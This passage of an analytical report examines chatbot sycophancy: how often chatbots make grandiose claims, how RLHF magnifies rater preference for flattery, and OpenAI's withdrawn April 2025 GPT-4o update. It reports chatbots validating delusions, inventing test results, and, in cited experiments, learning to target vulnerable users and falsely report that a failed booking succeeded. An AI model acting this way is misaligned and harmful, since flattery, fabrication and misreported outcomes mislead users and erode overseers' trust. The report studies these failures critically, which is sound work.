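Even at 12 percent, about one reply in eight would contain a claim of grand importance, and several of these users exchanged tens of thousands of messages. The finding that such claims were frequent in these logs is therefore fairly reliable, but 37.5 percent is probably too high. The researchers recommend using the tool only for broad statistics or as a first filter before people read the messages.

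### Grand claims and longer conversations

If praise keeps people talking, a company that wants engagement has a reason to allow it. Moore and colleagues looked for such a link by predicting, for each message, how much of the conversation was still to come. Their regression was:

log R = β₀ + β₁A + β₂f + error

R is the number of messages remaining, A is 1 if the message matches the code and 0 if it doesn't, and f is the fraction of the conversation already completed. The ratio of the expected remaining length with the behaviour to the expected remaining length without it is e^β₁. This ratio was more than 2 for expressions of romantic interest by either side, and more than 1.5 for messages in which the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. Grand significance was among the seven codes with the largest positive effects.

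This does not show that grand claims made anyone stay in a conversation. The remaining length R is the conversation's total length L multiplied by the fraction still to come, 1 − f, so log R equals log L plus log(1 − f). Once the regression has adjusted for f, nearly all the variation left to explain is in L. The regression in effect tests whether the behaviour is more frequent in longer conversations, which could be true for several reasons.

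Length itself could produce the grand claims. If chatbots become more grandiose as a conversation goes on, a grand claim is much more likely to appear by the midpoint of a 1,000-message conversation, after 500 messages, than by the midpoint of a 10-message one, after five. The longer conversation also has 500 messages left instead of five. Because the regression treats the two midpoints as equivalent, it would associate the grand claim with many more remaining messages even if the claim had no influence on the user.

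Differences between users could also produce the link. Someone who is sleepless and elated will type for hours and make grand claims, and a chatbot will tend to answer in kind. The researchers adjusted their margins of error because messages from one person resemble each other, but their regression has no term for the person, so it can't separate the effect of an excited user from that of a flattering chatbot. They are right to say in their abstract that such topics "could promote or result from" heavy use, but their conclusion that relational themes "promoted" very long conversations goes further than the evidence.

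A companion preprint analysed the same 19 people's messages and found that both users and chatbots drive delusions forward, according to Tech Policy Press' *We need to know more about how AI is affecting mental health*. Users can play a powerful role in starting a delusion, while the chatbot "acts as a flywheel" that keeps it going. That is a plausible account of Brooks's three weeks, but this study also only observed conversations. Testing whether praise prolongs use would require randomly assigning similar users to a more or less grandiose chatbot, which companies can do in an A/B test.

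### Counts of people who came forward

Press and support-group totals include only cases that came to the attention of reporters or the group. The New York Times identified nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. The Human Line Project, the organisation behind Brooks's support group, had at one point collected nearly 300 cases, and Audience Intelligence puts the number at 414 by the time the BBC completed its investigation. The increase may reflect publicity as much as new harm. Michigan Public reported that the support group had around 200 members in January 2026, but that figure counts members rather than cases.

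These totals probably overlap. The Times's coverage of Brooks brought people to the project, which, as Futurism noted, supplied many of the logs that Moore and colleagues studied. The totals also include cases that don't involve claimed discoveries. One man in the BBC's investigation waited with weapons for a van of killers that Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, had told him was coming.

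Therapists see people who never contact a reporter, so a survey of therapists might find cases that the other counts miss. The American Psychological Association surveyed licensed U.S. psychologists in April 2026. According to Scientific American's *1 in 3 psychologists say their patients use AI*, as many as 77 percent said their patients used AI. Among psychologists with patients who used chatbots, 15 percent reported distorted thinking or delusions in those patients, according to epocrates, a reference service for clinicians.

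The 15 percent figure is a share of psychologists, not patients, so a psychologist who had seen one deluded patient in a caseload of 40 would count the same as one who had seen ten. The question also covered any distorted thinking, whether or not a chatbot had caused it. Only 1,242 of the more than 19,700 psychologists invited completed the survey, a response rate of 6.3 percent, and those with a worrying case may have been more likely to respond. Health Populi's *Most psychologists say their patients use AI for mental health support* (2026) highlights that 97 percent believe chatbots could inadvertently reinforce negative behaviours, but this is a professional opinion about what could happen, not a measure of how often it does. The psychologists also reported benefits. Of those with patients who used chatbots, 68 percent said the patients felt supported or validated, though feeling validated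 may be part of the problem for someone with a false theory.

### Anthropic's study of Claude conversations

Companies can sample ordinary conversations, which outsiders generally can't. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, which makes Claude, though the results are not especially flattering.

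The researchers looked for what they call disempowerment, which includes forming inaccurate beliefs about reality. A small Claude model screened out conversations that seemed irrelevant, such as purely technical tasks, and a larger one rated the rest on a four-step scale from none to severe. A conversation had severe "reality distortion potential" if Claude confirmed delusional beliefs or supplied fabricated information. Brooks's conversations with ChatGPT would have met both criteria.

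About 1,140 of the 1.5 million conversations, or 0.076 percent, were severe cases. Separately, the researchers found signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief or acted on it in about 720 conversations, or 0.048 percent. They consider this a lower bound, because people may act on a false belief without returning to the conversation to mention it.

Users' beliefs most often became distorted when Claude validated them, and next most often when it gave unwarranted precision about things nobody could know. Outright fabrication was rare, so Brooks's case looks unusual, since invented test results did much to convince him. The conversations otherwise resemble his. Users typically sought validation, received it and built on it, and most of these conversations escalated. Some users claimed to be prophets or divine beings, and Claude answered with "CONFIRMED" and "you're not crazy".

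Sharma and colleagues give no figure for scientific or mathematical discoveries. The beliefs most often at issue were about what other people thought or felt. Moderate or severe potential for any kind of disempowerment appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 percent of those about software development. The rate was also low for science and technology. It could still be high among amateur theorists, because they would be a tiny minority among people getting help with homework and code.

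The ratings also have weaknesses. The researchers report that over 95 percent of the larger model's ratings were within one step of a human's. That is a lenient test on a four-step scale, because a rater who mistook moderate cases for severe ones would pass. The screening step missed somewhat more than a tenth of the conversations with moderate or severe signs. These errors work in opposite directions, and the published figures are not enough to tell which is larger.

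The 0.076 percent figure is a share of conversations, and it can't be converted into a share of people for two reasons. A person in a delusional spiral may return to a theory in dozens of separate chats, each fairly unremarkable when read alone. One obsessive user could also account for many of the flagged conversations.

Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate set of conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 on which users had left feedback. The share with moderate or severe signs rose, particularly after May 2025. The rise coincided with the release of new Claude models, but the mix of people leaving feedback may also have changed, and the researchers do not claim to know the cause. Users gave conversations with these signs a thumbs-up more often than average. People who rate conversations are self-selected too, but companies can use their ratings in training.

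### The missing denominator

To know how common false discovery claims are, we would need to know how many people believe them and how many could have come to believe them. The published figures provide neither number. The table shows how each figure would count a calm, healthy amateur who wrongly believes that he and a chatbot have proved a famous theorem.

| Figure | What it counts | Would the amateur be included? |
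|---|---|---|
| Nearly 50 | People the Times found who had mental health crises while using ChatGPT | No |
| 414 | Cases collected by the Human Line Project | Only if he or someone close to him reports it |
| 0.07 percent | ChatGPT users in a given week with possible signs of psychosis or mania, as OpenAI estimated in October 2025 | Probably not |
| 15 percent | Psychologists who reported distorted thinking or delusions in patients who use chatbots | Only if he is in therapy and his psychologist considers the belief distorted |
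| 0.076 percent | Claude conversations with severe reality distortion potential | Possibly, but mixed in with conspiracies and prophecies |
| 9 of 19 | Harmed users whose logs contained a pseudoscientific theory | Only if he says he was harmed and hands over his logs |

The logs that outsiders can read come from people who believe a chatbot harmed them, so they make typical chatbot behaviour look worse than it is. The logs also miss cases, because people who still believe in their discoveries seldom come forward. In the Claude conversations where people had adopted distorted beliefs, most expressed continued belief rather than regret. Many others would be too embarrassed to tell anyone. The net effect of these two biases is unknown.

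The logs also can't show how often people who receive grand claims from a chatbot are harmed, because they were selected from users who were harmed. Moore and colleagues can only use them to estimate how often harmed users received such claims. Suppose 8,000 of 800 million users falsely believe they have made a discovery, and all 8,000 have been told their ideas are historic. If 2 percent of the other users have been told the same, that is about 16 million people, and only about one in 2,000 of those who hear such praise has the false belief. If just 0.01 percent of the others have heard it, the proportion is one in 11, and the 19 logs would look the same in either case.

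### What a small rate means for ChatGPT

ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users by late 2025, according to the figure that Sharma and colleagues cite, so OpenAI's 0.07 percent amounts to more than 560,000 people in a single week.

The 560,000 are people whose messages in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT did not necessarily cause any of these cases, since people who are already ill use it too. Multiplying by 52 would not give an annual total, because many of the same people would appear week after week. If OpenAI's method wrongly flagged even one user in 2,000, those mistakes would account for 400,000 of the 560,000.

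Sharma and colleagues make a similar calculation for a hypothetical chatbot with 100 million conversations a day. At the rate they found for Claude, about 76,000 of those conversations would have severe potential to distort the user's beliefs. This assumes that the other chatbot and its users behave like Claude and its users, which nobody has checked.

No one has measured the rate of false discovery claims among chatbot users. With 800 million weekly users, a rate of one in a million would mean 800 people, and one in 10,000 would mean 80,000. The Human Line Project has collected 414 cases of all kinds, which is compatible with either rate. These cases show that such experiences extend beyond a handful of people in the news, but not whether they are rare or fairly common.

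A company could narrow this range considerably by taking a random sample of users, rather than conversations, finding those who discuss theories of their own, asking specialists to judge the theories, and tracking the users' confidence over several weeks. Moore and colleagues ask companies to share anonymised data on harmful and borderline cases with independent researchers, which would help outsiders check the result. OpenAI's estimate of psychosis and mania shows that by October 2025 it could search its traffic for rare signs of trouble, and it could have searched for claims of scientific breakthrough in much the same way.

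## How can training on human approval teach a model to praise weak ideas?

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters' slight preference for flattering answers can produce a model that flatters most of the time. This happens because RLHF converts the raters' choices into a numerical reward and then trains the model to maximise that reward.

### From choices to a reward

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that he has discovered a formula, n² + n + 41, that gives a prime number for every whole number n, and asks what it thinks. The formula works for every n from 0 to 39, so it would impress most people who tried a few values. One possible answer calls the formula a remarkable insight. Another points out that n = 40 gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. A rater reads both answers and marks the better one.

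The developer collects many thousands of such choices and uses them to train a reward model, which gives any answer a score r. The usual method, the Bradley-Terry model, assumes that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(a beats b) = σ(r_a − r_b), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t)

If two answers have equal scores, raters are expected to choose each one half the time. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. If 60 percent of raters choose the flattering answer, its score should exceed the other answer's by r_a − r_b = ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.405.

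The score doesn't record why raters chose an answer. Some may have chosen answer a because it was friendlier, and others because they didn't check 1,681. The reward model also scores answers that no rater has seen, so a preference it learned from comments on poems and business plans can affect the score of a reply about physics.

The developer then adjusts the chatbot to earn high scores, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is needed because the reward model is a reasonable guide only to answers fairly similar to those that people compared. For a prompt x and an answer y, let π₀(y|x) be the probability that the starting model gives that answer and π(y|x) the probability that the trained model does. Training tries to maximise

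average of r(x,y) − β × average of ln[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)]

where both averages are over the trained model's answers. The second average, called the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is zero if the model hasn't changed. The number β sets the price of change, so a small β lets the model go a long way in pursuit of reward.

At the best solution, r − β ln(π/π₀) is the same for every answer. If it were higher for one answer than for another, the developer could improve the total by moving a little probability from the second to the first. Rearranging gives

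π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β)

Training therefore multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's score, then rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1.

### A small preference, magnified

The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose the starting model gives the flattering answer 20 percent of the time and the correction 80 percent of the time, for odds of 1 to 4. Training multiplies those odds by exp(0.405/β), or 1.5^(1/β). If β is 0.5, the factor is 2.25 and the trained model flatters about 36 percent of the time. If β is 0.1, the factor is about 58 and it flatters about 94 percent of the time. Users would then see the correction about one time in 15, even though four in ten raters preferred it.

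| Raters who prefer the flattering answer | Flattery after training, β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52.5% | 22% | 23% | 40% |
| 56% | 24% | 29% | 74% |
| 60% | 27% | 36% | 94% |

The example simplifies real training by comparing only two answers. Real answers also differ in accuracy, clarity and length, and raters reward those qualities too. A flattering but wrong answer may lose more reward for its error than it gains for its flattery. The example also assumes that the reward model matches the raters perfectly and that training reaches the exact optimum, but developers stop after a limited number of steps. The effect of β also depends on the scale of the rewards, so 0.1 in one company's system can't be compared with 0.1 in another's.

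### When training makes agreement more common

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out the exact condition under which this kind of training increases agreement with a user's false belief. Let g be 1 for an answer that agrees and 0 for one that doesn't. In the notation used here (they write β for its inverse), their first theorem is

change in the rate of agreement = Cov₀(g, e^(r/β)) / Z

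The factor e^(r/β) is the weight that training puts on an answer, and Z is the average weight over the starting model's answers. Cov₀ is the covariance between agreement and weight over those answers, so it is positive if agreeing answers tend to have larger weights. In the worked example with β = 0.5, the covariance is 0.2 × 0.8 × (2.25 − 1) = 0.2 and Z is 1.25. The rate of flattery therefore rises by 0.2 / 1.25 = 0.16, from 20 to 36 percent.

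When the optimisation is weak, meaning that β is large, the theorem reduces to a "mean-gap condition", under which agreement becomes more common if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than correcting ones. When the optimisation is strong, rare answers with very high scores can matter more than the average. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while corrections score 0 except for one in a hundred that scores 10. Corrections have the lower average, so weak optimisation increases agreement. But at β = 1 the average weight is about 2.7 for agreeing answers and 221 for corrections, so agreement falls sharply. Conversely, a few flattering answers with very high scores can make flattery more common even if it usually scores badly.

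The covariance also depends on how often the starting model agrees. Shapira and colleagues conclude that the effect practically disappears if the model is confident enough in the facts that it almost never agrees with a false belief. This protection weakens as the developer optimises harder. If 60 percent of raters prefer flattery and β is 0.1, a model that flatters 1 percent of the time before training would do so 37 percent of the time afterwards.

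They also derive a correction, which subtracts a penalty λ from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief:

λ = max{0, β ln(m₁/m₀)}

Here m₁ is the average weight of agreeing answers and m₀ that of correcting ones. In the worked example, λ is 0.5 × ln 2.25, or 0.405, which exactly cancels the raters' preference and brings flattery back to 20 percent. This method changes the trained model less than any other way to stop training from increasing agreement, but it doesn't reduce the 20 percent that was there at the start.

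Shapira and colleagues did not test the penalty, but they cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy. A larger problem is that the penalty applies only to prompts that contain a false belief, so someone has to identify those beliefs. This is easy for a claim about n² + n + 41 but much harder for a long manuscript that redefines time.

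They tested how often real reward models score agreement above correction. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first answer, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. They then scored the replies with three public reward models with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters. Agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts, so the bias towards agreement affects some questions but not most.

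They then applied best-of-N selection, drawing N answers from a model and keeping the one with the highest score. As N grew, the share of sycophantic answers rose on the prompts where agreement had scored better and fell on the others. This fits the theory but was to be expected, because they had used the same reward model to score agreement and to select the answers. They also compared a model before and after full RLHF training and found that it was more sycophantic afterward.

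The researchers acknowledge that the reward models may have been responding to an encouraging tone rather than to agreement itself, because the agreeing replies came from a model instructed to support the user. This makes little practical difference for someone with a weak theory, since a reward for sounding encouraging would also favour praise.

### What raters choose

The formulas show what training would do if people preferred flattery, but not whether they do. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues looked for this preference in the data Anthropic used to train its early assistants. They had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or empathetic, then fitted a regression to predict from those labels which answer the rater had chosen.

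Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer raters chose, though not always the best. Raters in the same data also favoured truthful answers. No feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, for example from 50 to 56 percent. The middle row of the table above shows how much even a 56 percent preference could matter if the optimisation were strong enough.

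Sharma and colleagues also wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 common misconceptions. They compared replies that convincingly agreed with replies that corrected the user. Claude 2's reward model scored the agreeing reply above a bare correction 95 percent of the time. It usually gave a higher score to a correction that came with an explanation, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing reply still won 45 percent of the time. (The agreeing replies were unusually persuasive, because the researchers had picked each one from 4,096 attempts.)

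Human raters without internet access also usually preferred the explained correction, but they too became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. None of them had written the prompts or was known to hold the misconception, so their pride didn't depend on the user being right. Many apparently just couldn't tell a convincing falsehood from the truth. An original theory of physics would be even harder to judge, because there is no encyclopedia article to check it against.

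A larger analysis by researchers at Meta is less damning of the raters. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separates warranted from unwarranted agreement, which most earlier work did not do. The researchers used a language model to judge whether each user's claim was valid and how far each answer agreed with it. Two of the three datasets contain choices by paid annotators: HH-RLHF, which was also the source of the 2023 study's pairs, and Community Alignment, which had annotators in five countries. The third, Chatbot Arena, contains votes by members of the public on answers to their own prompts.

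| Dataset | Preferred answer agreed more | Preferred answer agreed less | Difference | Difference for valid claims about the user's own actions or work | Difference for unverifiable claims about the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +15.1 | +8.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +11.5 | +7.9 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | +3.1 | −1.5 |

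In all three datasets, the two answers most often agreed with the user to the same degree. Where they differed, the more agreeable answer won about 59 percent of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena and about 52.5 percent in Community Alignment. These rates are close to the top and bottom rows of the illustrative table, but the table alone doesn't show how the trained model will behave. The more agreeable answer may have won because it was also clearer or more complete, and many users were right.

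Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple explanation that annotators teach models to flatter because annotators like agreement. This seems fair as a description of the raters, but it is less reassuring about the models. As the researchers note, raters can have good reasons to reward agreement with valid claims, and the model may still learn a broader link between agreeing and reward. In two of the datasets, the preference for agreement also persists where nobody can verify the user's claim about their own work, which is roughly the position of an amateur with a new theory.

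Raters can also introduce errors that have nothing to do with the user's beliefs. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stressful working conditions change which answers annotators prefer, perhaps in favor of those that offer immediate emotional support. Random mistakes tend to cancel out over many labels, but a shift that affects many raters in the same direction doesn't. If rested raters chose flattery 50 percent of the time and exhausted ones 70 percent, and each group supplied half the labels, the reward model would learn a 60 percent preference for flattery, however many labels the company bought. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose a way to test their hypothesis but report no results. They also note that most public evidence of strain among annotators comes from people who label harmful content, not from people who rank chatbot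 answers.

### When users do the rating

Companies can also train on a user-feedback signal, a reward computed from users' own reactions such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, as OpenAI did in the update it withdrew in April 2025. A paid rater usually judges a stranger's conversation and has nothing to gain from the answer, whereas a user rating praise of his own theory wants the theory to be true. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that training makes a model more sycophantic when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answers, because people who hold the misconception in a prompt will favour answers that confirm it.

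The model also knows much more about a user than about a paid rater. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what a model can do with that information. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained for safety, and trained it further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing users. In one setting, the simulated users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as return to drug use, and rated it highly if it supported them. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot was encouraging them.

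Most real users wouldn't reward such advice, so the researchers reduced the share of simulated users who did. Even when only 2 percent did, the model learned to recognise these vulnerable users from their background descriptions and encouraged only them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The descriptions had hinted that these users were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, but the result held when the researchers removed those hints.

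The optimum of RLHF suggests why a model can learn to flatter some users even when only a small minority prefer it, although Williams and colleagues used a different training method. The formula applies separately to every prompt x, so if a prompt reveals what kind of user wrote it, the preferences of the other 98 percent don't affect the response. Suppose those 98 percent prefer corrections 60 percent of the time, the remaining 2 percent prefer flattery 60 percent of the time, and β is 0.1. Starting again from 20 percent flattery, the trained model would flatter the majority less than 1 percent of the time and the minority 94 percent of the time. Its overall rate would fall to about 2 percent, so a company that looked only at the average would think it had nearly solved the problem.

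Similarly, in the simulations, the model's scores on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity were no different after training with 2 percent vulnerable users. The obvious remedies worked poorly. Adding ordinary safety data, even as three quarters of the training material, barely reduced the harmful advice but made the model look better on the tests.

Another of their settings may be more relevant to Allan Brooks's case. A user asked the chatbot to book a ticket, the booking tool failed, and the user could see only what the chatbot reported. Users tended to give poor ratings when the chatbot admitted the error, so it learned to report that the booking had succeeded. When the researchers filtered out conversations that another model judged harmful, the chatbot stopped lying and began to talk users out of travelling. ChatGPT similarly told Brooks that it had broken encryption when its programs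 had failed, and he couldn't see the failure either. Training on approval can therefore lead a chatbot to invent results as well as give praise, though there is no evidence that such training caused ChatGPT to invent the results it gave Brooks.

These experiments used simulated rather than real users, and some behaved implausibly, as Williams and colleagues acknowledge. When they repeated the training with Google's Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, problematic behaviour again rose sharply. They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues from the same year, in which RLHF led models to mislead human evaluators about whether their answers were correct. However, those evaluators were judging answers to factual and coding questions, not seeking approval for their own ideas.

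### Warmth without a reward for agreement

A company can make its model more sycophantic without training on anyone's preferences. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) had a model rewrite the chatbot's replies in 3,667 pairs of messages from real conversations, making the tone warmer while keeping the same content. They then used ordinary supervised training, with no reward model or raters, to teach five models, including GPT-4o, to imitate the rewritten replies.

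The warmer models made more mistakes than the original models on questions with known answers. The error rate rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on questions that invite common misconceptions, 5.2 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.43 points, from starting rates between 4 and 35 percent. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than any of these averages. When the user also stated a false belief, the gap between the warm and original models grew to 11 points.

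The researchers checked several other explanations for the errors. The warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from one small model on one test, so a general loss of ability didn't explain the errors. Two models trained on the same conversations in a cold, direct style had error rates at most 3 percentage points higher than the originals, and in some conditions 13 points lower. Asking for warmth in a system prompt, instead of training for it, also increased errors, but by less and not as consistently. A later version of the study, published in *Nature*, claims more cautiously in its title that warmth training "can reduce accuracy".

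The gap was widest, at 11.9 points, when users said they were sad. Expressions of closeness to the model made no significant difference, and the gap narrowed to 5.23 points when users expressed admiration for the model or deferred to it. On this evidence, Brooks's affection for "Lawrence" would not have made a warm model any less accurate.

A company that trains a model to be warm intends the tone but may not foresee the errors. Something similar can happen when developers replace human raters with language models. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

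They then trained a small Llama model against 20 such sets of instructions and against 20 sets that rewarded the opposite of each value. After 1,000 steps, the first group agreed inappropriately in 39.88 percent of tests and the second in 36.93 percent. The gap had grown steadily from 0.34 points at step 10 to a modest 2.95 points. The researchers had also chosen values that were likely to cause trouble, and 20 values chosen at random pushed the model in both directions. A developer who asks for supportiveness could therefore get some extra agreement by accident, but this experiment doesn't come close to explaining three weeks of unbroken praise.

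### From agreement to grandeur

None of these studies tested whether people reward grandiose framing, and the evidence that people reward agreement doesn't show whether they do. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used a scale that runs from strong challenge to explicit validation, so a reply of "yes, that's correct" would get the same top score as one telling the user they had changed mathematics forever.

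The closest evidence in the 2023 study comes from a test in which Sharma and colleagues asked five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta to comment on mathematical solutions, arguments and poems. The assistants were often more positive about the same text when the user claimed to have written it or to like it. This is close to praising a weak idea because of who had it, but it is much milder than calling someone a genius.

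Some evidence also suggests that annotators don't generally prefer grandiose answers. When people in the Community Alignment data made unsupported claims about themselves, annotators preferred the less validating answer by 7.7 points. The other two datasets had too few such cases to measure. A paid annotator may well find it ridiculous for a chatbot to compare a stranger to Einstein over his theory of everything, but the stranger may not. Training on users' own feedback could therefore reward grandiose framing that training on paid annotators' ratings would discourage.

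A reward model could also come to favour grand claims by extrapolation. If raters often preferred "good idea" to a neutral reply, the model may score "brilliant idea" higher and "historic discovery" higher still, though no rater ever compared them. Training a model heavily to maximise an imperfect reward can eventually make its answers worse by the standard the reward was meant to represent, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note, citing work by Leo Gao and colleagues. Researchers call this general problem overoptimisation. The penalty for moving away from the starting model limits it, but only for answers that the starting model was unlikely to give.

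Researchers could fairly easily test whether people prefer grand praise to plain agreement. They could take amateur theories, write pairs of replies that agree equally and differ only in whether they call the theory historic, and ask both paid raters and the people who wrote the theories to choose between them.

### What was there before RLHF

RLHF can only change how often a model gives answers it could already give. In the formula for the optimum, an answer that starts with a probability of zero keeps it after training, whatever its reward. The model must therefore have learned grand praise at an earlier stage, for example when it learned to predict press releases, biographies of great scientists and posts on enthusiasts' forums.

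Before RLHF, a model can already have some tendency toward sycophancy, not just the ability. Sharma and colleagues measured sycophancy throughout the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2 and found it was already present at the start. They infer that the initial training on text and the supervised training on example answers probably both contributed. Two forms then increased during reinforcement learning. Claude 2 became more likely to repeat a user's mistakes, such as attributing a poem to the wrong poet, and its feedback on arguments depended more on whether the user liked them.

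The same reward model had a different effect when the researchers started from an earlier version of Claude. Using it for best-of-N selection made the answers less likely to repeat mistakes or accept a user's wrong answer. This is consistent with the covariance theorem, in which the direction of change depends on the starting model's answers as well as on the reward. The result also means nobody can tell from a company's preference data alone whether its chatbot will become more sycophantic.

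Later training still matters even if sycophancy starts earlier. Sharma and colleagues point out that if Claude 2's reward model had strongly penalised sycophancy, reinforcement learning should have removed it, but it didn't.

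## Did companies put engagement ahead of accuracy?

The best evidence of how a company weighs users' approval against other aims comes from an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and withdrew it within days because it flattered people heavily. The company has published two explanations. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Some spoke with the company's approval, while others asked for anonymity because they feared losing their jobs.

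### The April 2025 update

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

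Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* collects two further explanations from staff. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer, wrote that the update launched with a system message that had unintended effects. Joanne Jang, who led Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said the company had not built enough nuance into its use of feedback.

Before a release, OpenAI ran automated tests of skills such as mathematics and coding, and safety tests that focused mostly on misuse by malicious users. Experienced staff also did a "vibe check" by talking with the model, and a small number of users tried it in an A/B test. None of the tests that decided a launch measured sycophancy. Engineers had built many versions of the April update, and the few that scored best for intelligence and safety went into the A/B test. Staff came to call the winning version HH.

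| Point | What OpenAI has stated | What the Times reports, and on whose word |
|---|---|---|
| A/B test | The users who tried the model seemed to like it | Users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to come back daily (four employees) |
| Testers' doubts | Some testers said the behaviour "felt" slightly off, but hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy | Model Behavior said HH felt off (one member of the team) and opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy (three employees) |
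| Reason for release | Positive signals from users outweighed the testers' subjective doubts | Performance metrics "won out over vibes" (the reporters' summary) |
| Version restored | An earlier one "with more balanced responses" | GG, from late March, which Altman had also criticised (his post on X) |

The two accounts conflict on whether anyone had identified the problem as sycophancy before release. Both could be accurate if the team discussed it on Slack, a workplace messaging service, without recording it as a finding of the test. Even by its own account, OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while" and had written rules discouraging the behaviour, but had no launch test for it. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

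OpenAI also says that it launched the update because users liked it, but the claim that HH brought people back more often depends on anonymous employees. That claim is plausible, because OpenAI says its A/B tests measure usage patterns, but neither the company nor the Times gives the figures.

Some retellings go further than the reporting supports. The Decoder says in *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* that management approved the release "to prioritize engagement metrics". Hill and Valentino-DeVries leave open how much managers valued return visits for their own sake and how much as a sign of a better product.

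HH had passed the intelligence tests, so OpenAI didn't have to choose a model that was worse at mathematics to get one that people liked. It gave up the model's tendency to tell users when their ideas were bad, which it wasn't measuring.

OpenAI clearly intended a more appealing personality. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement after the withdrawal, says the adjustments were meant to make the default personality "feel more intuitive and effective". Whether OpenAI knowingly accepted the flattery depends on what was said in that Slack channel. If the three employees are right, the company had a specific warning and released HH anyway. By OpenAI's account, the warning was vague and the flattery was closer to a side effect, although a simple test would probably have revealed it.

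Another warning was more relevant to Allan Brooks. In March 2025, Altman and other leaders received a series of puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe to them. Altman asked a few lieutenants to look into it. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, confirmed this on the record and said the emails alerted the company to "new behaviour we hadn't seen before".

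These emails are the closest thing to evidence that OpenAI knew about false discovery claims before April. But they came from delighted users, so they didn't look like reports of harm. At the time, OpenAI's investigators were searching conversations for fraud and foreign influence operations, not psychological distress. Hill and Valentino-DeVries don't report whether the people who approved HH had seen the emails.

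### The version OpenAI restored

Users complained about HH as soon as it appeared. One mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT answered that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began fully restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

That version was GG, which was also sycophantic. Altman admitted on X that ChatGPT had become "too sycophant-y and annoying" over its last couple of updates, and GG was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI chose GG over older versions to keep its gains in mathematics, science and coding. OpenAI therefore kept a model that flattered people partly because it performed better technically, which is almost the opposite of the usual charge that the company put engagement ahead of accuracy.

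Brooks asked ChatGPT about pi on 6 May, eight days after the rollback began, when GG was presumably still the default. OpenAI had accepted GG's general tendency to flatter, since its chief executive had described the problem in public and the company kept the model in service. That doesn't show that OpenAI foresaw ChatGPT making up code-breaking results for three weeks.

*Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), a Wall Street Journal article, suggests why going back one version was not enough. It reports that OpenAI's shift from professional evaluators towards one-click user feedback had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic and had also raised the number of people using ChatGPT each day. A person who worked on the model called the increase a "wow" bump.

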